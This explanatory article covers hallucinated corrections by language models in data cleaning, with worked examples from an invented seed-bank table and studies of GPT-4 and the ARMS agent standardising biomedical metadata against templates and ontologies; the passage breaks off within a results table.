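# Hallucinated corrections by language models in data cleaning

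## What counts as a valid repair

Data cleaning means correcting wrong, missing or inconsistent entries in a table before anyone relies on it. *HoloClean* (Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues, 2017), which describes a cleaning program of the same name, divides the work into detection, which finds the cells with wrong values, and repair, which replaces those values. For decades, programs did both by applying rules and counting. More recently, people have used large language models, which write the new value as text. The results are often very good, but a model can also produce a hallucinated correction, which is a plausible value that breaks the rules for the data or that nothing in the information available to the model supports. If a hallucinated correction enters the table without a warning, flag or failed check, it is called a silent error.

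Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models*, a survey of the field, describe detection as judging an existing value and repair as generating a new one. Anyone can tell that "Germny" in a column of countries is wrong, but the right replacement depends on facts outside the cell. Detection can be difficult too, because an odd value may be a rare but genuine observation or follow an unwritten convention, as Fadlallah (2026) points out in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*. Fadlallah therefore gives a cleaning program six possible actions, and only two of them, safe repair and conditional repair, change the data. The other four are to flag the value, preserve it, send it to a person, or reject a proposed repair.

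### A table and its rule sheet

A specification is the set of rules that fix which fields a record has and which values each field may hold. It can take the form of a data dictionary, a template, a code list or a style convention. Take an invented seed bank that keeps this table:

| Row | Country | Town | Weight (g) | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germny | Holzminden | 12.5 | K-2207 |
| 2 | FR | Lyon | 8.0 | K-1145 |
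| 3 | PL | Gdańsk | 9.1 g | K-2207 |
| 4 | Austr. | | 4.4 | K-3310 |
| 5 | PL | Kraków | 6.2 | M. Weber |

Its rule sheet has four lines:

- Country: a two-letter code from the international list ISO 3166-1 alpha-2.
- Town: free text, or blank.
- Weight: grams to one decimal place, with no unit.
- Collector: the person's number in the seed bank's staff register.

The country codes are a controlled vocabulary, meaning a closed list of permitted terms. The collector's number is an identifier, a code that stands for one entity.

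Suppose someone gives a model only row 1, without the rule sheet, and asks it to clean the row. A natural answer is "Germany", which corrects the spelling but breaks the rule, because the valid value is "DE". A program that groups samples by country code will fail to match either entry, but the table is now worse in one respect, because the misspelling "Germny" at least made the error easy to notice. The other rows would have helped, because a model that sees "FR" and "PL" in the same column can work out that the column holds codes.

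Real specifications look much like this one. Darwin Core is a standard for records of plants, animals and other organisms, and according to GBIF's *Darwin Core* page, its country-code field should use the same two-letter ISO codes. Some of its other rules would be hard to guess. According to TDWG's *Darwin Core Quick Reference Guide* (2023), the field for the uncertainty of a map position, in metres, should be left empty when the uncertainty is unknown, and zero is not a valid value. A model that fills the blank with 0 breaks this rule, even though the number looks harmless.

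One organisation's specification does not determine what is valid for another. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, in *Country. Alpha2. Code* (2006), defines the two-letter code for government projects and warns that some industries use a different scheme, such as the three-letter one. Under the three-letter scheme, the valid entry in row 1 would be "DEU", and knowledge about Germany is not enough to tell which scheme applies.

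### True, valid and faithful

A repair is true if it matches the world, valid if the specification permits it, and faithful if it preserves what the original source recorded. In row 1, "DE" is all three, which makes it easy to treat them as one property. They come apart as soon as the source itself contains a mistake. Say a collector gathers seed in Passau, a German town on the Austrian border, and writes "Austria" on the packet. A cleaner could put any of these in the country column:

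| Value written | True | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | yes | no | no |
| FR | no | yes | no |
| Austria | no | no | yes |
| DE | yes | yes | no |
| AT | no | yes | yes |

The top three lines each show a different property holding alone. The bottom two are the serious candidates, and the rule sheet doesn't settle which is right, since both codes are on the list. The seed bank needs "DE" if it wants a map of where its plants grew, or "AT" if it wants a searchable copy of its packets. The rule sheet lacks a source priority, a stated rule on which source to follow when the table, outside records and the model's own knowledge disagree.

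Darwin Core avoids some of these choices by giving the two purposes separate fields. According to TDWG, the "locality" field may contain text edited to standardise it or correct apparent errors, while "verbatimLocality" holds the original description. A cleaner can therefore edit "locality" without losing the original.

### What the input allows

Only some errors contain the information needed to correct them. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2027), which tests models on hospitals and films under invented names, sorts errors into three classes by what the cleaner can recover from the input, given the convention the data should follow.

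- **Locally reversible.** A known conversion restores the value. In row 3, "9.1 g" becomes "9.1" once the unit is gone, and nobody needs to look anything up.
- **Constrained.** The input narrows the choice to a few candidates without necessarily settling it. "Austr." in row 4 could be short for Austria or Australia, so the answer is "AT" or "AU", and the blank town gives no help.
- **Underdetermined.** The needed value or mapping is absent. Row 5 holds a name where the rules demand a register number, and no operation on the letters of "M. Weber" will produce that number.

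Yang and colleagues class misspelled names that have a matching candidate as constrained, and "Germny" is a mild case. Given the rule sheet and code list, "DE" is the only sensible candidate. Without them, the cleaner has no reason to prefer "DE" to "Germany" or "DEU".

So an error's class depends on the input as well as on the error itself. If the staff register is attached, "M. Weber" becomes a simple lookup, unless the register lists two people called M. Weber, in which case the error is constrained. The classes also don't account for what a model may have memorized in training. It might supply a famous film's catalogue number even though the table lacks it, but it will not have memorized the staff numbers of a small seed bank.

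Three terms for dealing with missing evidence recur in the cases below. Retrieval means fetching outside text or records during the task and giving them to the model. *RetClean* (2023), for example, presents a system that searches a collection of tables supplied by an expert in the subject. A check digit is an extra digit computed from the rest of a code. A program can use it to catch most mistyped codes, but not to confirm that a well-formed code belongs to the right person or thing. Abstention means leaving a value unchanged or blank, or sending it to a person, instead of guessing.

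A specification can call for abstention, and the valid way to abstain varies from field to field. TDWG recommends leaving the municipality field blank when a place might lie in one of several municipalities, and describing the doubt in another field. The guide calls for the word "unknown" when nobody knows the reference system behind a pair of coordinates.

### Scoring repairs

Evaluations compare a model's output with reference values, the values that the evaluation treats as correct. Yang and colleagues use the standard measures. Let E be the number of cells that were wrong at the start, P the number of cells the model changed, and R the number of wrong cells that it set to the reference value. Then:

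- precision = R / P, the share of edits that were correct repairs;
- recall = R / E, the share of errors that the model repaired;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

Suppose a model receives the seed table one row at a time, without the rule sheet, and makes five edits:

| Cell | Before | Model's value | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
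| Row 1, country | Germny | Germany | DE |
| Row 2, weight | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Row 3, weight | 9.1 g | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Row 4, country | Austr. | Australia | AT |
| Row 5, collector | M. Weber | Max Weber | K-1892 |

The table had four errors, so E is 4. The model changed five cells, one of which was already correct, and only the edit in row 3 matches the reference. Precision is 1/5 = 0.20, recall is 1/4 = 0.25, and F1 is about 0.22.

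The detection score is much higher than the repair score. It includes every wrong cell that the model changed, whatever it wrote there. That gives 4 true positives instead of 1, so precision is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 4/4 = 1, and F1 is about 0.89. The model found all four errors but repaired only one, which the detection score alone would not show.

If the model abstains on everything except row 3, recall stays at 0.25 because the abandoned edits had repaired nothing. Precision rises to 1 and F1 to 0.40. The score still treats "Germany" and "Max Weber" as equally wrong, although a person could easily change "Germany" to "DE", while "Max" is a first name that the model made up.

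### From listed candidates to free text

Older cleaning programs could also write wrong values, but they chose from a narrower set. Rekatsinas and colleagues describe three approaches. Rule-based programs look for the smallest set of changes that makes the table satisfy its rules. Dictionary-based programs match rows against an outside list, such as a directory of addresses, and cannot repair anything the list doesn't cover. Statistical programs favour values that often occur together elsewhere in the table.

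The paper's example shows how a rule-based repair can be valid and false. Four records of Chicago food inspections describe one restaurant at one address. Two have the correct postcode, 60608, and two have 60609. Two of the rules are that records with the same business name must share a postcode, and that records with the same postcode must share a city. One of the records with the correct postcode has a different business name and a misspelled city, "Cicago". The other conflicts with all three remaining records, because it shares a business name with the two 60609 records and a postcode with the "Cicago" record. The smallest change that satisfies every rule is to replace that record's correct postcode with 60609. The program does this and leaves "Cicago" alone, so the resulting table breaks no rule but contains one more error than before.

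Repair was the weak part of the field. When Rekatsinas and colleagues ran one existing program of each type on real datasets, the average F1 was below 0.35, and in many cases a program made no correct repairs. HoloClean combined the three kinds of evidence in one probability model and reached an average precision of about 90% and recall of about 76%. It also attaches a probability to each repair, so people can check the doubtful ones.

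Without outside knowledge, programs of this generation usually chose a replacement from the values already present in the same column. HoloClean narrows the list further. It keeps a candidate only if the candidate appears often enough alongside some other value in the row:

Pr(candidate | other value) = rows containing both / rows containing the other value

Row 1 of the seed table is an example. Its collector, K-2207, appears in two rows, one with "Germny" and one with "PL", so each gets 1/2. No other value in row 1 occurs anywhere else, so the program must either keep the misspelling "Germny" or change it to "PL", which would record the sample as Polish. No row contains "DE", so the program cannot write it unless someone supplies a dictionary that does. For the same reason, it cannot make up a code.

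Language models removed that limit. In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022) turned each row into a line of text listing its field names and values in order, and had GPT-3 continue the line where a value was missing. They saw the model's stored knowledge as a replacement for rules that engineers had to write by hand. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 filled in 88.4% of the missing values correctly on a table of restaurants and 98.5% on Buy, a table of products, compared with 33.1% and 16.2% for HoloClean.

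The examples mattered a good deal. Without them, GPT-3 still filled in 70.9% and 84.6% of the values, but when Narayan and colleagues asked it to detect errors in two other tables, its F1 scores were 6.9 and 0.0 out of 100. With ten examples, the scores were 97.8 and 99.1. According to the paper, the examples help partly by conveying the finer meaning of the particular dataset. A rule sheet would supply some of the same information.

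Chen and colleagues list plausible but incorrect values among the risks of having a model fill gaps directly. The basic method doesn't restrict the output to values from a column or a code list, so a model can write "DE" as easily as "Germany" in a table where "DE" has never appeared.

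## GPT-4 corrects lung cancer sample records without the standard

Sundaram, Solomon and colleagues at Stanford ran a test similar to the seed-bank example on real scientific records in *Structured Knowledge Base Enhances Effective Querying of Large Language Models* (2024). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 correct 200 descriptions of human samples, once without the standard's specification and once with it in the prompt. Reviewers judged that 79% of the fields in the original records followed the standard. GPT-4 raised this to 80% without the specification, which was not a statistically significant change, and to 97% with it.

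### The records and their standard

The descriptions came from BioSample, a public repository that the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) maintains. A BioSample record describes the material used in an experiment, such as a piece of tissue or a tube of blood, as a list of field names and values. NCBI's *BioSample Attributes* page gives "tissue:liver" as an example. Scientists search these descriptions, called metadata, to find data they can reuse, and they can miss a sample if its tissue field contains an odd value.

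Submitters to BioSample often ignored its rules. Gonçalves and Musen (2019), in *The variable quality of metadata about biological samples used in biomedical experiments*, checked a June 2017 copy of the repository, which held 6.6 million records. Nine of its fields require a term from a particular ontology, a controlled vocabulary that also defines relations between its terms. Only 32% of the values in those fields were terms from the right ontology. One submitter had entered "lung_squamous_carcinoma" as a disease, which didn't match only because of the underscores.

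For the tissue field, Sundaram and colleagues took their terms from UBERON, an ontology of animal anatomy. *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* (Mungall, Torniai and colleagues, 2012) reported that it had more than 6,500 entries, each with its own identifier. The entry for "lung", UBERON:0002048, covers the lungs of birds as well as mammals. Another entry states that every pulmonary alveolus is part of a lung, so a program searching for lung samples can also return samples of alveoli, but only if their records contain a term or identifier that the program recognises.

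The specification was a template from the Center for Expanded Data Annotation and Retrieval (CEDAR), a Stanford project. *Knowledge Engineering for Open Science* (Musen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that a CEDAR template lists the fields that describe one kind of experiment, with each field's name and data type. If a field's values come from a controlled vocabulary, the template also identifies the ontology, branch of an ontology or short list that supplies them. A person who fills in the template on CEDAR's website picks these values from a menu, whereas GPT-4 received the template as text.

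### One record in three versions

Sundaram and colleagues chose their 200 records at random from human samples whose descriptions mention lung cancer. One of them had four fields:

| Original | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with the template |
|---|---|---|
| isolate: TN_32 | Sample Isolate Identifier: TN_32 | isolate: TN_32 |
| age: 67 | Age of Donor: 67 | age: 67 |
| sex: female | Sex of Donor: Female | sex: female |
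| tissue: lung cancer | Sampled Tissue: Lung (afflicted with cancer) | tissue: lung |
| | | disease: lung cancer |

The obvious error in the original record is that it lists lung cancer, a disease, as a tissue. GPT-4 detected this without help. But it didn't have the standard, which requires an UBERON term in this field, so it changed the entry to "lung (afflicted with cancer)". This is a hallucinated correction of the same kind as "Germany" in the seed table. A person can understand it, but a program that searches the tissue field for the value "lung" will miss the record.

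Without the standard, GPT-4 also renamed all four fields in this record, although the original names were already right. Gonçalves and Musen list "isolate", "age", "sex" and "tissue" among the fields that BioSample requires for human samples. GPT-4 repaired none of the record's values.

With the template, GPT-4 kept the names and split the faulty entry in two, putting the organ under "tissue" and the illness under "disease". It also added ten lines that are not in the table. Five contain only "NA", and one, "sample_type: Tissue", appears twice.

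The split is valid, but the four original fields do not establish that it is correct. Someone who entered "lung cancer" as a tissue may have had a piece of lung or a tube of blood from a lung cancer patient. GPT-4 chose lung, which is more likely. The same step produced an error in another record, where GPT-4 with the template entered "lung" as the tissue although the original record described a plasma sample. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the mistake to how often "lung" and "lung cancer" appeared in the record. Both "plasma" and "lung" are UBERON terms, so checking the value against the ontology would not catch the error. A stricter template would not have caught it either, because CEDAR templates cannot yet express rules that relate one field to another, as Musen and colleagues acknowledge.

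### What the scores measure

Three of the paper's authors reviewed the records: a paediatrics researcher, an immunology researcher and a medical data scientist. They counted the errors in each version and computed its adherence:

adherence = 1 − (errors / number of fields)

The original record above has one error in four fields, which gives a score of 0.75. The template version has 15 lines, so it would score 0.93 with one error. Adding fields therefore raises the score even if the number of errors stays the same, and a field containing "NA" is easy to get right.

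Sundaram and colleagues also reported the number of errors per record, which does not fall just because a record has more fields. It fell from 1.64 in the originals to 0.85 with the template. An adherence of 79% with 1.64 errors implies about 8 fields per record, and 97% with 0.85 errors implies about 28. If the template version had stayed at 8 fields, 0.85 errors would have meant an adherence of about 89%. Fewer errors therefore account for roughly 10 of the 18 points gained and extra fields for the other 8, so the rise to 97% overstates the template's benefit.

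The results were clearest for field names. In the original records, 70.17% of the names followed the standard. This rose to 76.79% after GPT-4 worked alone and to 100% when it had the template. On average, GPT-4 alone improved field names slightly, though it made them worse in the record above. The perfect score with the template is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 could copy the names from the prompt.

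For the last measure, a program checked the values for tissue, disease and cell type against the terms in UBERON, the Disease Ontology and the Cell Ontology. The share that matched rose from 40% in the originals to 77% with the template. This is lower than the reviewers' 97% partly because the program tested only these three fields, which have strict vocabularies, while the reviewers also scored easy ones such as age and sex. The program also checked only that each value was a valid term, so it would reject "Lung (afflicted with cancer)" and accept "lung" for the plasma sample. Only a person comparing the two versions would notice the error.

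The reviewers' scores have a weakness too, because the reviewers often disagreed. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two people rank the same items, ranged from 0.33 to 0.46 across pairs of reviewers. Ignoring ties, two reviewers comparing the same two records would agree on which was better about 67% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the disagreement to people having no settled view of what good metadata looks like. All three reviewers consistently rated the template versions highest, but they had also co-written the paper, and the long template records would have been easy to recognise.

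### What GPT-4 was asked to do

The unaided test does not show whether GPT-4 could follow the standard on its own, because the prompt left the standard out. The prompt introduced the record as a lung cancer patient's sample and included the instruction "Ensure that the field names and field values make sense." It did not mention BioSample's rules, CEDAR or UBERON. "Sampled Tissue: Lung (afflicted with cancer)" does make sense, arguably more than the original did, but the reviewers scored it against the standard.

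The second prompt changed both the information and the task, because it included the template and told GPT-4 to make the record adhere to it. A third prompt that named the standard without supplying the template would have separated the two changes. Sundaram and colleagues report something close to this in their discussion. GPT-4 alone could not produce links to ontologies even when they explicitly asked for them, but it did better once they added the name of the required ontology. This suggests that a clearer request would not have been enough. They give no figures for this result, so it carries less weight than the main comparison.

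GPT-4's training data may have included BioSample records, but these would have been a poor guide to the metadata standard. Musen and colleagues argue that nobody can learn a standard from datasets whose creators ignored it. Two-thirds of the ontology values that Gonçalves and Musen checked were invalid.

The study also covered only one disease, one repository and one model. GPT-4 is now several generations old. A newer model might guess BioSample's conventions correctly more often, but it would still be guessing if it were prompted only for values that make sense.

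### Searching the corrected records

*Toward total recall* (Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen, 2026) reports a larger follow-up test in which GPT-4 had a written specification in both conditions. The test used 4,800 records on lung, liver and ovarian cancer, half from BioSample and half from the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), an NCBI database of gene activity experiments. GPT-4 corrected each record once with BioSample's official data dictionary in the prompt and once with the CEDAR template. GEO had no comparable dictionary or template, so the researchers reused the relevant parts of BioSample's.

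Instead of asking reviewers to grade the results, they searched them. Each query asked for one tissue, such as "tissue:lung", and returned only records whose tissue field matched the word exactly. The main measure was recall, which for a search means the share of relevant records that it returns:

| Database | Original records | GPT-4 with data dictionary | GPT-4 with template |
|---|---|---|---|
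| BioSample | 20% | 21% | 82% |
| GEO | 15% | 3% | 44% |

Precision, the share of returned records that were relevant, rose from 58% to 66% with the template, averaged over both databases. The differences in recall were statistically significant for BioSample but not for GEO.

The middle column is the most informative because GPT-4 had an official specification there and gained almost nothing. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, Sundaram and Musen's *Toward Total Recall* (2025), put recall with the dictionary at 44% and 32% for the two databases, although it too described the improvement as minor. A likely reason for the small gain appears in the prompts, which that version prints. The dictionary's entry for disease names the Disease Ontology, but its entry for tissue calls only for a "term" and names no vocabulary. The template's tissue entry requires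 a value from UBERON.

Given the dictionary and a record with "tissue: lung cancer", GPT-4 moved "lung cancer" to the disease field and left out the tissue field. This is defensible, since the record never named a tissue, but a search for lung samples will miss the record. In a GEO record, GPT-4 with the dictionary wrote "NSCLC tumor" (NSCLC is non-small-cell lung cancer) where the search required "lung".

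The researchers had no independent record of where the samples came from, so they measured recall against reference values generated by keyword rules. For example, if the original tissue field contained "lung", the reference value was "lung", and if it contained "blood" or "PBMC" (a preparation of blood cells), the reference value was "blood". Under these rules, "lung cancer" becomes "lung" regardless of where the sample actually came from. A short program that applied the same rules to the same field would score 100%. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 with the template turns varied entries into short, searchable terms, which is useful, but it can't show that those terms are true.

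The rules sometimes counted GPT-4's correct answers as mistakes. For example, when a record mentioned the liver only in its free-text description, the rules missed it and marked GPT-4's "liver" as wrong. But GPT-4 also made real errors with the template, most often in long records. It sometimes changed a correct "blood" to "lung", probably because the word "lung" appeared elsewhere in the record. Sundaram, Gonçalves and Musen recommend that people review the corrections, and they built a search tool that shows the original and corrected records side by side. Without the original, a user could not notice such a change, because "lung" is a valid value.

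Even the template prompt gave GPT-4 only the name of the ontology, not its thousands of terms, so the model had to recall that UBERON contains "lung". That is easy for a common organ, but models do worse on rare terms and in large ontologies, according to research cited in *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026). The system in that paper looks the terms up instead. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) still describes non-standard labels as a common issue with language models, and points to methods that tie each answer to a formal ontology term.

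## HuBMAP records corrected with the standard available to look up

*Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (Hardi, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMS, a system that looks up the ontology terms that GPT-4 had to recall in the lung cancer tests. ARMS is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and works with the results. Its tools fetch the full metadata template for a record and search BioPortal, an online repository of more than 1,200 biomedical ontologies.

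Hardi and colleagues tested ARMS on 839 old records for which they had expert corrections. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra on the records once without the ARMS tools and once with them. The tools raised overall precision from 56% to 93% and recall from 51% to 85%. Most of the model's errors without the tools were wrong values, whereas the most common error with them was a blank field.

### Records that were valid when written

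The records belong to the Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP), a US government-funded project mapping the cells of the healthy human body. It holds more than 10,000 datasets from over 40 institutions (Fisher, Hardi and colleagues, 2026, *The HuBMAP Framework for Advancing Data FAIRness*). Each dataset has a record describing the assay, the laboratory procedure that produced it. Each type of assay has its own template in CEDAR, the Stanford template system from the BioSample study.

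The 839 records are older than these templates and followed looser rules. The old rules for RNA sequencing are still on HuBMAP's *Sequence Assays* page. They required a laboratory to name the model of its sequencing machine but accepted the name in any form, including "NovaSeq". The current rules, on HuBMAP's *RNAseq* page, restrict the field to a list that includes "NovaSeq 6000", "NovaSeq X" and "NovaSeq X Plus" but not "NovaSeq" alone.

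Formats changed as well. Laboratories used to separate read lengths with slashes and now have to use commas, and "TRUE" became "Yes". Many entries in these records were therefore valid when written and became errors only when the specification changed.

### How ARMS corrects a record

ARMS takes an old record and the identifier of the template the record should now follow. It fetches the template from CEDAR to get each field's description, data type, required format and vocabulary.

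It then maps the old fields to the new ones in two passes. Matching similar names is not enough. For example, the link for the new field "preparation_protocol_doi" comes from the old field "protocols_io_doi". Some old records also have a field called "section_prep_protocols_io_doi", which links to the protocol for a different stage of the work, and ARMS chose it by mistake in an earlier version of the test. Laboratories also put some values in the wrong field, such as a machine's model in the vendor field.

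For each field that has a vocabulary, ARMS next searches BioPortal for the old value, limiting the search to the ontology that the template specifies or to one branch of it. BioPortal returns candidate terms with their official labels and identifiers, and the model chooses among them. For the remaining fields, ARMS follows the template's description and format, for instance by turning a bare document identifier into a full web link.

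In the paper's example, ARMS changes "NovaSeq" to "NovaSeq 6000". The new value is valid, but the old entry alone doesn't determine it, because the RNA sequencing list includes two other NovaSeq models. In the seed table's terms, the error is constrained, and ARMS needs the rest of the record to identify the right model. The reagent kit could be enough, since the permitted kit names include the machine they are for. Users can also instruct ARMS to keep the original value and flag it for human review when several candidates are equally plausible.

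If ARMS finds no valid value, it leaves the field empty. The earlier version kept the old value when a search failed, which preserved some trivial errors. For example, it kept the invalid microscope name "AxioScan.Z1" because BioPortal returned nothing for it, although the permitted term, "Axio Scan.Z1", differs only by a space.

The released software, described on PyPI's *ARMS Agent* page, also restricts the output to a structure built from the template. This prevents the model from making up field names, as GPT-4 did when it renamed "tissue" to "Sampled Tissue".

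### What the baseline had

The reference values came from a review led by an experimental biologist, who checked the old records against laboratory protocols and manufacturers' documents, moved misplaced values, filled gaps and replaced non-standard terms. This produced 2,568 pairs of old and corrected records. Hardi and colleagues used 839 of these pairs, covering 12 types of assay in sequencing, imaging and mass spectrometry. The templates have 23 to 48 fields each.

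The baseline was the same model with a single prompt and no tools. The prompt contained:

- the old record;
- the names of the fields to fill in;
- the names of the vocabularies for the fields that have one.

The baseline prompt did not contain the field descriptions, data types, required formats or permitted terms. It reproduced the template prompt from the group's BioSample search test, so the baseline had more help than the unaided GPT-4 in the first lung cancer test.

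Precision in this test is the share of the values a system wrote that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference values that it reproduced. Both measures include values that needed no correction, unlike the repair scores for the seed table. Dividing one by the other shows how much each system wrote:

recall / precision = values written / reference values

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of values a system wrote per reference value. This is 0.51 / 0.56 for the baseline and 0.85 / 0.93 for ARMS, or about 0.91 for both. For every 100 reference values, the baseline wrote about 51 correct values and 40 wrong ones, while ARMS wrote about 85 correct values and 6 wrong ones. ARMS did not achieve its higher precision simply by writing fewer values.

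### Naming a vocabulary and supplying its terms

The difference was largest in the ontology fields, whose values must come from a controlled vocabulary, where precision rose from 36.5% to 91.9%. The baseline had the name of the vocabulary for each field, but nearly two-thirds of the values it wrote were wrong.

The vocabulary explains much of this. HuBMAP's ontology fields use a list called the HuBMAP Research Attributes Value Set. Fisher and colleagues explain that the project compiled it from established ontologies and added entries when none had a suitable term. BioPortal's *HuBMAP Research Attributes Value Set* (2024) page shows only 564 entries in December 2024, but more than 110 versions over the previous two years, or about one a week. A model may have seen some version of the list in training, but it can't tell which entries have changed since.

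Many of the entries would also be hard to write correctly from general knowledge. One permitted reagent kit entry is "Illumina; NovaSeq 6000 S4 Reagent v1.5 Kit (200 Cycles); PN 20028313", where PN stands for part number. The entry for the 300-cycle version has a different part number and a different word order, "Reagent Kit v1.5". A model could correctly identify the kit a laboratory used and still fail to produce the valid string.

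Ordinary words cause the same problem. In the earlier version of the test, the baseline wrote "nanogram" where the list has "ng", and "nucleus" where it has "single nucleus". "Nucleus" had been a permitted value under HuBMAP's old rules, though in a different field. Both answers make sense to a biologist, but exact-match scoring counts them as fully wrong.

Hardi and colleagues removed one tool at a time to find out which mattered. The table shows the results for ontology fields. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the number of wrong values written per 100 reference values.

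| Available to the model | Precision | Recall | Wrong values per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field and vocabulary names (baseline) | 36.5% | 33.1% | 58 |
| Full template only | 59.9% | 55.4% | 37 |
| Term search only | 80.3% | 57.2% | 14 |
| Template and term search | 91.9% | 79.9% | 7 |

The template helps by explaining what each field is for, but it can't replace the permitted terms. For example, HuBMAP's description of the field for the material entering an assay gives "tissue" as the value for bulk sequencing, but the permitted term is "tissue (bulk)". A model that followed the description would write an invalid value.

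With term search alone, the model wrote far fewer wrong values but left more fields blank. It wrote about 71 values per 100 reference values, compared with 87 when it had both tools. This is likely because the value set mixes machines, kits, units and many other things, and the model lacked the template showing which part of the set applied to each field.

For fields without a vocabulary, the template raised precision from 70.4% to 94.4% and recall from 62.6% to 88.1%, and adding term search made no appreciable difference. Each of these partial tests ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

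The experiment did not test a prompt that included the permitted terms. The whole value set, a few hundred entries, would fit in a prompt and might have worked as well as the search. The results show that the model needs the terms, but not that it needs an agent to get them. Search has clearer advantages when an ontology is too large to paste in or the list changes every week. According to PyPI, the released version of ARMS stores its lookups for only 24 hours by default, so its terms are rarely much out of date.

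The baseline's inconsistency across repeated runs also suggests that it was guessing. Hardi and colleagues ran both systems three times on all the records. In ontology fields, the baseline gave the same answer all three times in 78.7% of cases, compared with 95.4% for ARMS. In the other fields, the baseline was slightly more consistent than ARMS (94.9% against 92.2%), probably because it often copied the old value unchanged.

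Once the model could look terms up, its size mattered little for ontology fields. The researchers ran ARMS on four of the assay types with three OpenAI models and with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which anyone can download. On two of the four types, every model matched all the reference values in these fields. The cheapest OpenAI model cost about half a cent per record, compared with 7.7 cents for GPT-5.6-Terra. These were single runs on 199 records, and they don't show how the other models would have done without tools. In the earlier version of the paper, the tools raised accuracy on ontology fields from 38% to 72% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 78% for GPT-5-mini.

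HuBMAP is a favourable setting for this approach because its records have detailed templates and a value set built to match them. BioPortal lists Hardi as the contact person for that value set. Many repositories have neither detailed templates nor a matching value set, so an agent would have no written rules to look up.

### From wrong values to blanks

Hardi and colleagues sorted the remaining disagreements with the reference into three groups. A substitution is a value that differs from the reference value, an omission is a blank where the reference has a value, and an insertion is a value where the reference has a blank. They counted each distinct disagreement once per assay type, however many records repeated it.

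The baseline had 715 distinct disagreements, of which 491 were substitutions and 224 were omissions or insertions. ARMS had 461, of which 98 were substitutions, 304 were omissions and 59 were insertions. Distinct omissions therefore rose in number as well as in share.

The researchers used a program to divide ARMS's disagreements further:

| ARMS compared with the reference | Ontology fields | Other fields |
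|---|---|---|
| Substitution, differing only in format | 0 | 23 |
| Substitution, value found in the old record | 3 | 43 |
| Substitution, value not in the old record | 21 | 8 |
| Omission, expected value in the old record | 13 | 216 |
| Omission, expected value not in the old record | 59 | 16 |
| Insertion, value copied from the old record | 0 | 48 |
| Insertion, value not explicitly in the old record | 7 | 4 |

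The third row contains the corrections most likely to be hallucinated. In 29 cases ARMS gave a string that was not the expected value and appears nowhere in the old record. That does not prove that the model made the string up, because a correct lookup will often produce new text too. For example, "NovaSeq 6000" does not appear in a record that lists only "NovaSeq". Of the 29 strings, 21 were in ontology fields, where ARMS could have chosen a real but wrong term from BioPortal.

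The count could also be too low, because the program put a substitution in the second row if the value occurred anywhere in the old record, even in an unrelated field. A made-up "12" would be counted there if the record contained a 12 for some other reason. Still, 29 is small compared with the baseline's 491 substitutions, although that total covers all three kinds.

Many of the omissions in ontology fields involved facts the old record did not contain. The curator could consult protocols and product documents, while ARMS had only the record, the template and BioPortal. The earlier version of the paper gives the fields for unique molecular identifiers (UMIs) as an example. A UMI is a short sequence that labels an individual molecule before copying, so an analysis program can recognise duplicates. The current template requires the UMI's length, its starting position and the file that contains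 it. Under the old rules, only version 3 had fields for these, so earlier records lack them.

Someone who knows the kit can look up the answers. According to *Chromium Single Cell 3’ v3*, a technical note from the manufacturer, 10x Genomics, the first read of that kit captures a 16-letter barcode and a 12-letter UMI. The previous version's UMI had 10 letters, as noted in HuBMAP's old rules. The current list permits both 10 and 12, so if a record doesn't specify the kit's version, a model that guesses 12 will always produce a valid value, even when it is wrong. Hardi and colleagues suggest giving ARMS a tool for searching protocols and product catalogues, which could help it fill more of these fields.

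### What a blank costs

HuBMAP uses some of this metadata to decide how to process a dataset. It has three processing workflows for one assay that measures which parts of the DNA are accessible in single cell nuclei. Fisher and colleagues explain that the size and position of the barcode determine which workflow a dataset goes through. If those fields are blank, the program can't choose a workflow until someone fills them in. A permitted but wrong value can send the dataset through the wrong workflow without any warning.

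A blank is also easier to find than a wrong value. HuBMAP's current rules require the barcode and UMI fields for RNA sequencing, so a simple check for empty required fields would catch every omission there but miss a wrong value from the permitted list. A move from substitutions to omissions therefore makes some errors easier to detect. That is usually an improvement, though how much of one depends on how each kind of error harms the people using the data.

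In 229 of the 304 distinct omissions, the expected value was somewhere in the old record, but ARMS failed to carry it over. Replacing the old records with the corrected ones would lose those values. Keeping both versions preserves them, so a curator can use them to fill the blanks.

### Repeated values and invalid references

The main scores count every field in every record, so common values have a large influence. If 100 records name the same machine, one correct lookup can produce 100 matches. Hardi and colleagues therefore also calculated deduplicated scores, which give repeated values much less weight. Deduplicated recall counts each distinct value in a field once per assay type. On this measure, ARMS still did much better than the baseline in ontology fields but had no advantage in the others, where it reproduced 84.3% of the distinct values and the baseline 84.8%.

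This is partly because some reference values were themselves invalid. The curator had left in entries that broke the current rules, and a system that copied them received credit. The researchers checked the reference records against the templates for wrong data types, wrong formats and terms missing from closed lists. If any value in a field failed, they excluded that field for every record of the same assay type. This removed 2,725 of the 28,257 fields in the 839 records, or nearly a tenth. The table gives the deduplicated scores before and after the exclusion.

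| | Baseline | ARMS |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology fields, precision | 32.2% → 33.5% | 87.8% → 92.7% |
| Ontology fields, recall | 29.7% → 33.8% | 67.4% → 84.7% |
| Other fields, precision | 68.1% → 65.5% | 86.0% → 85.7% |
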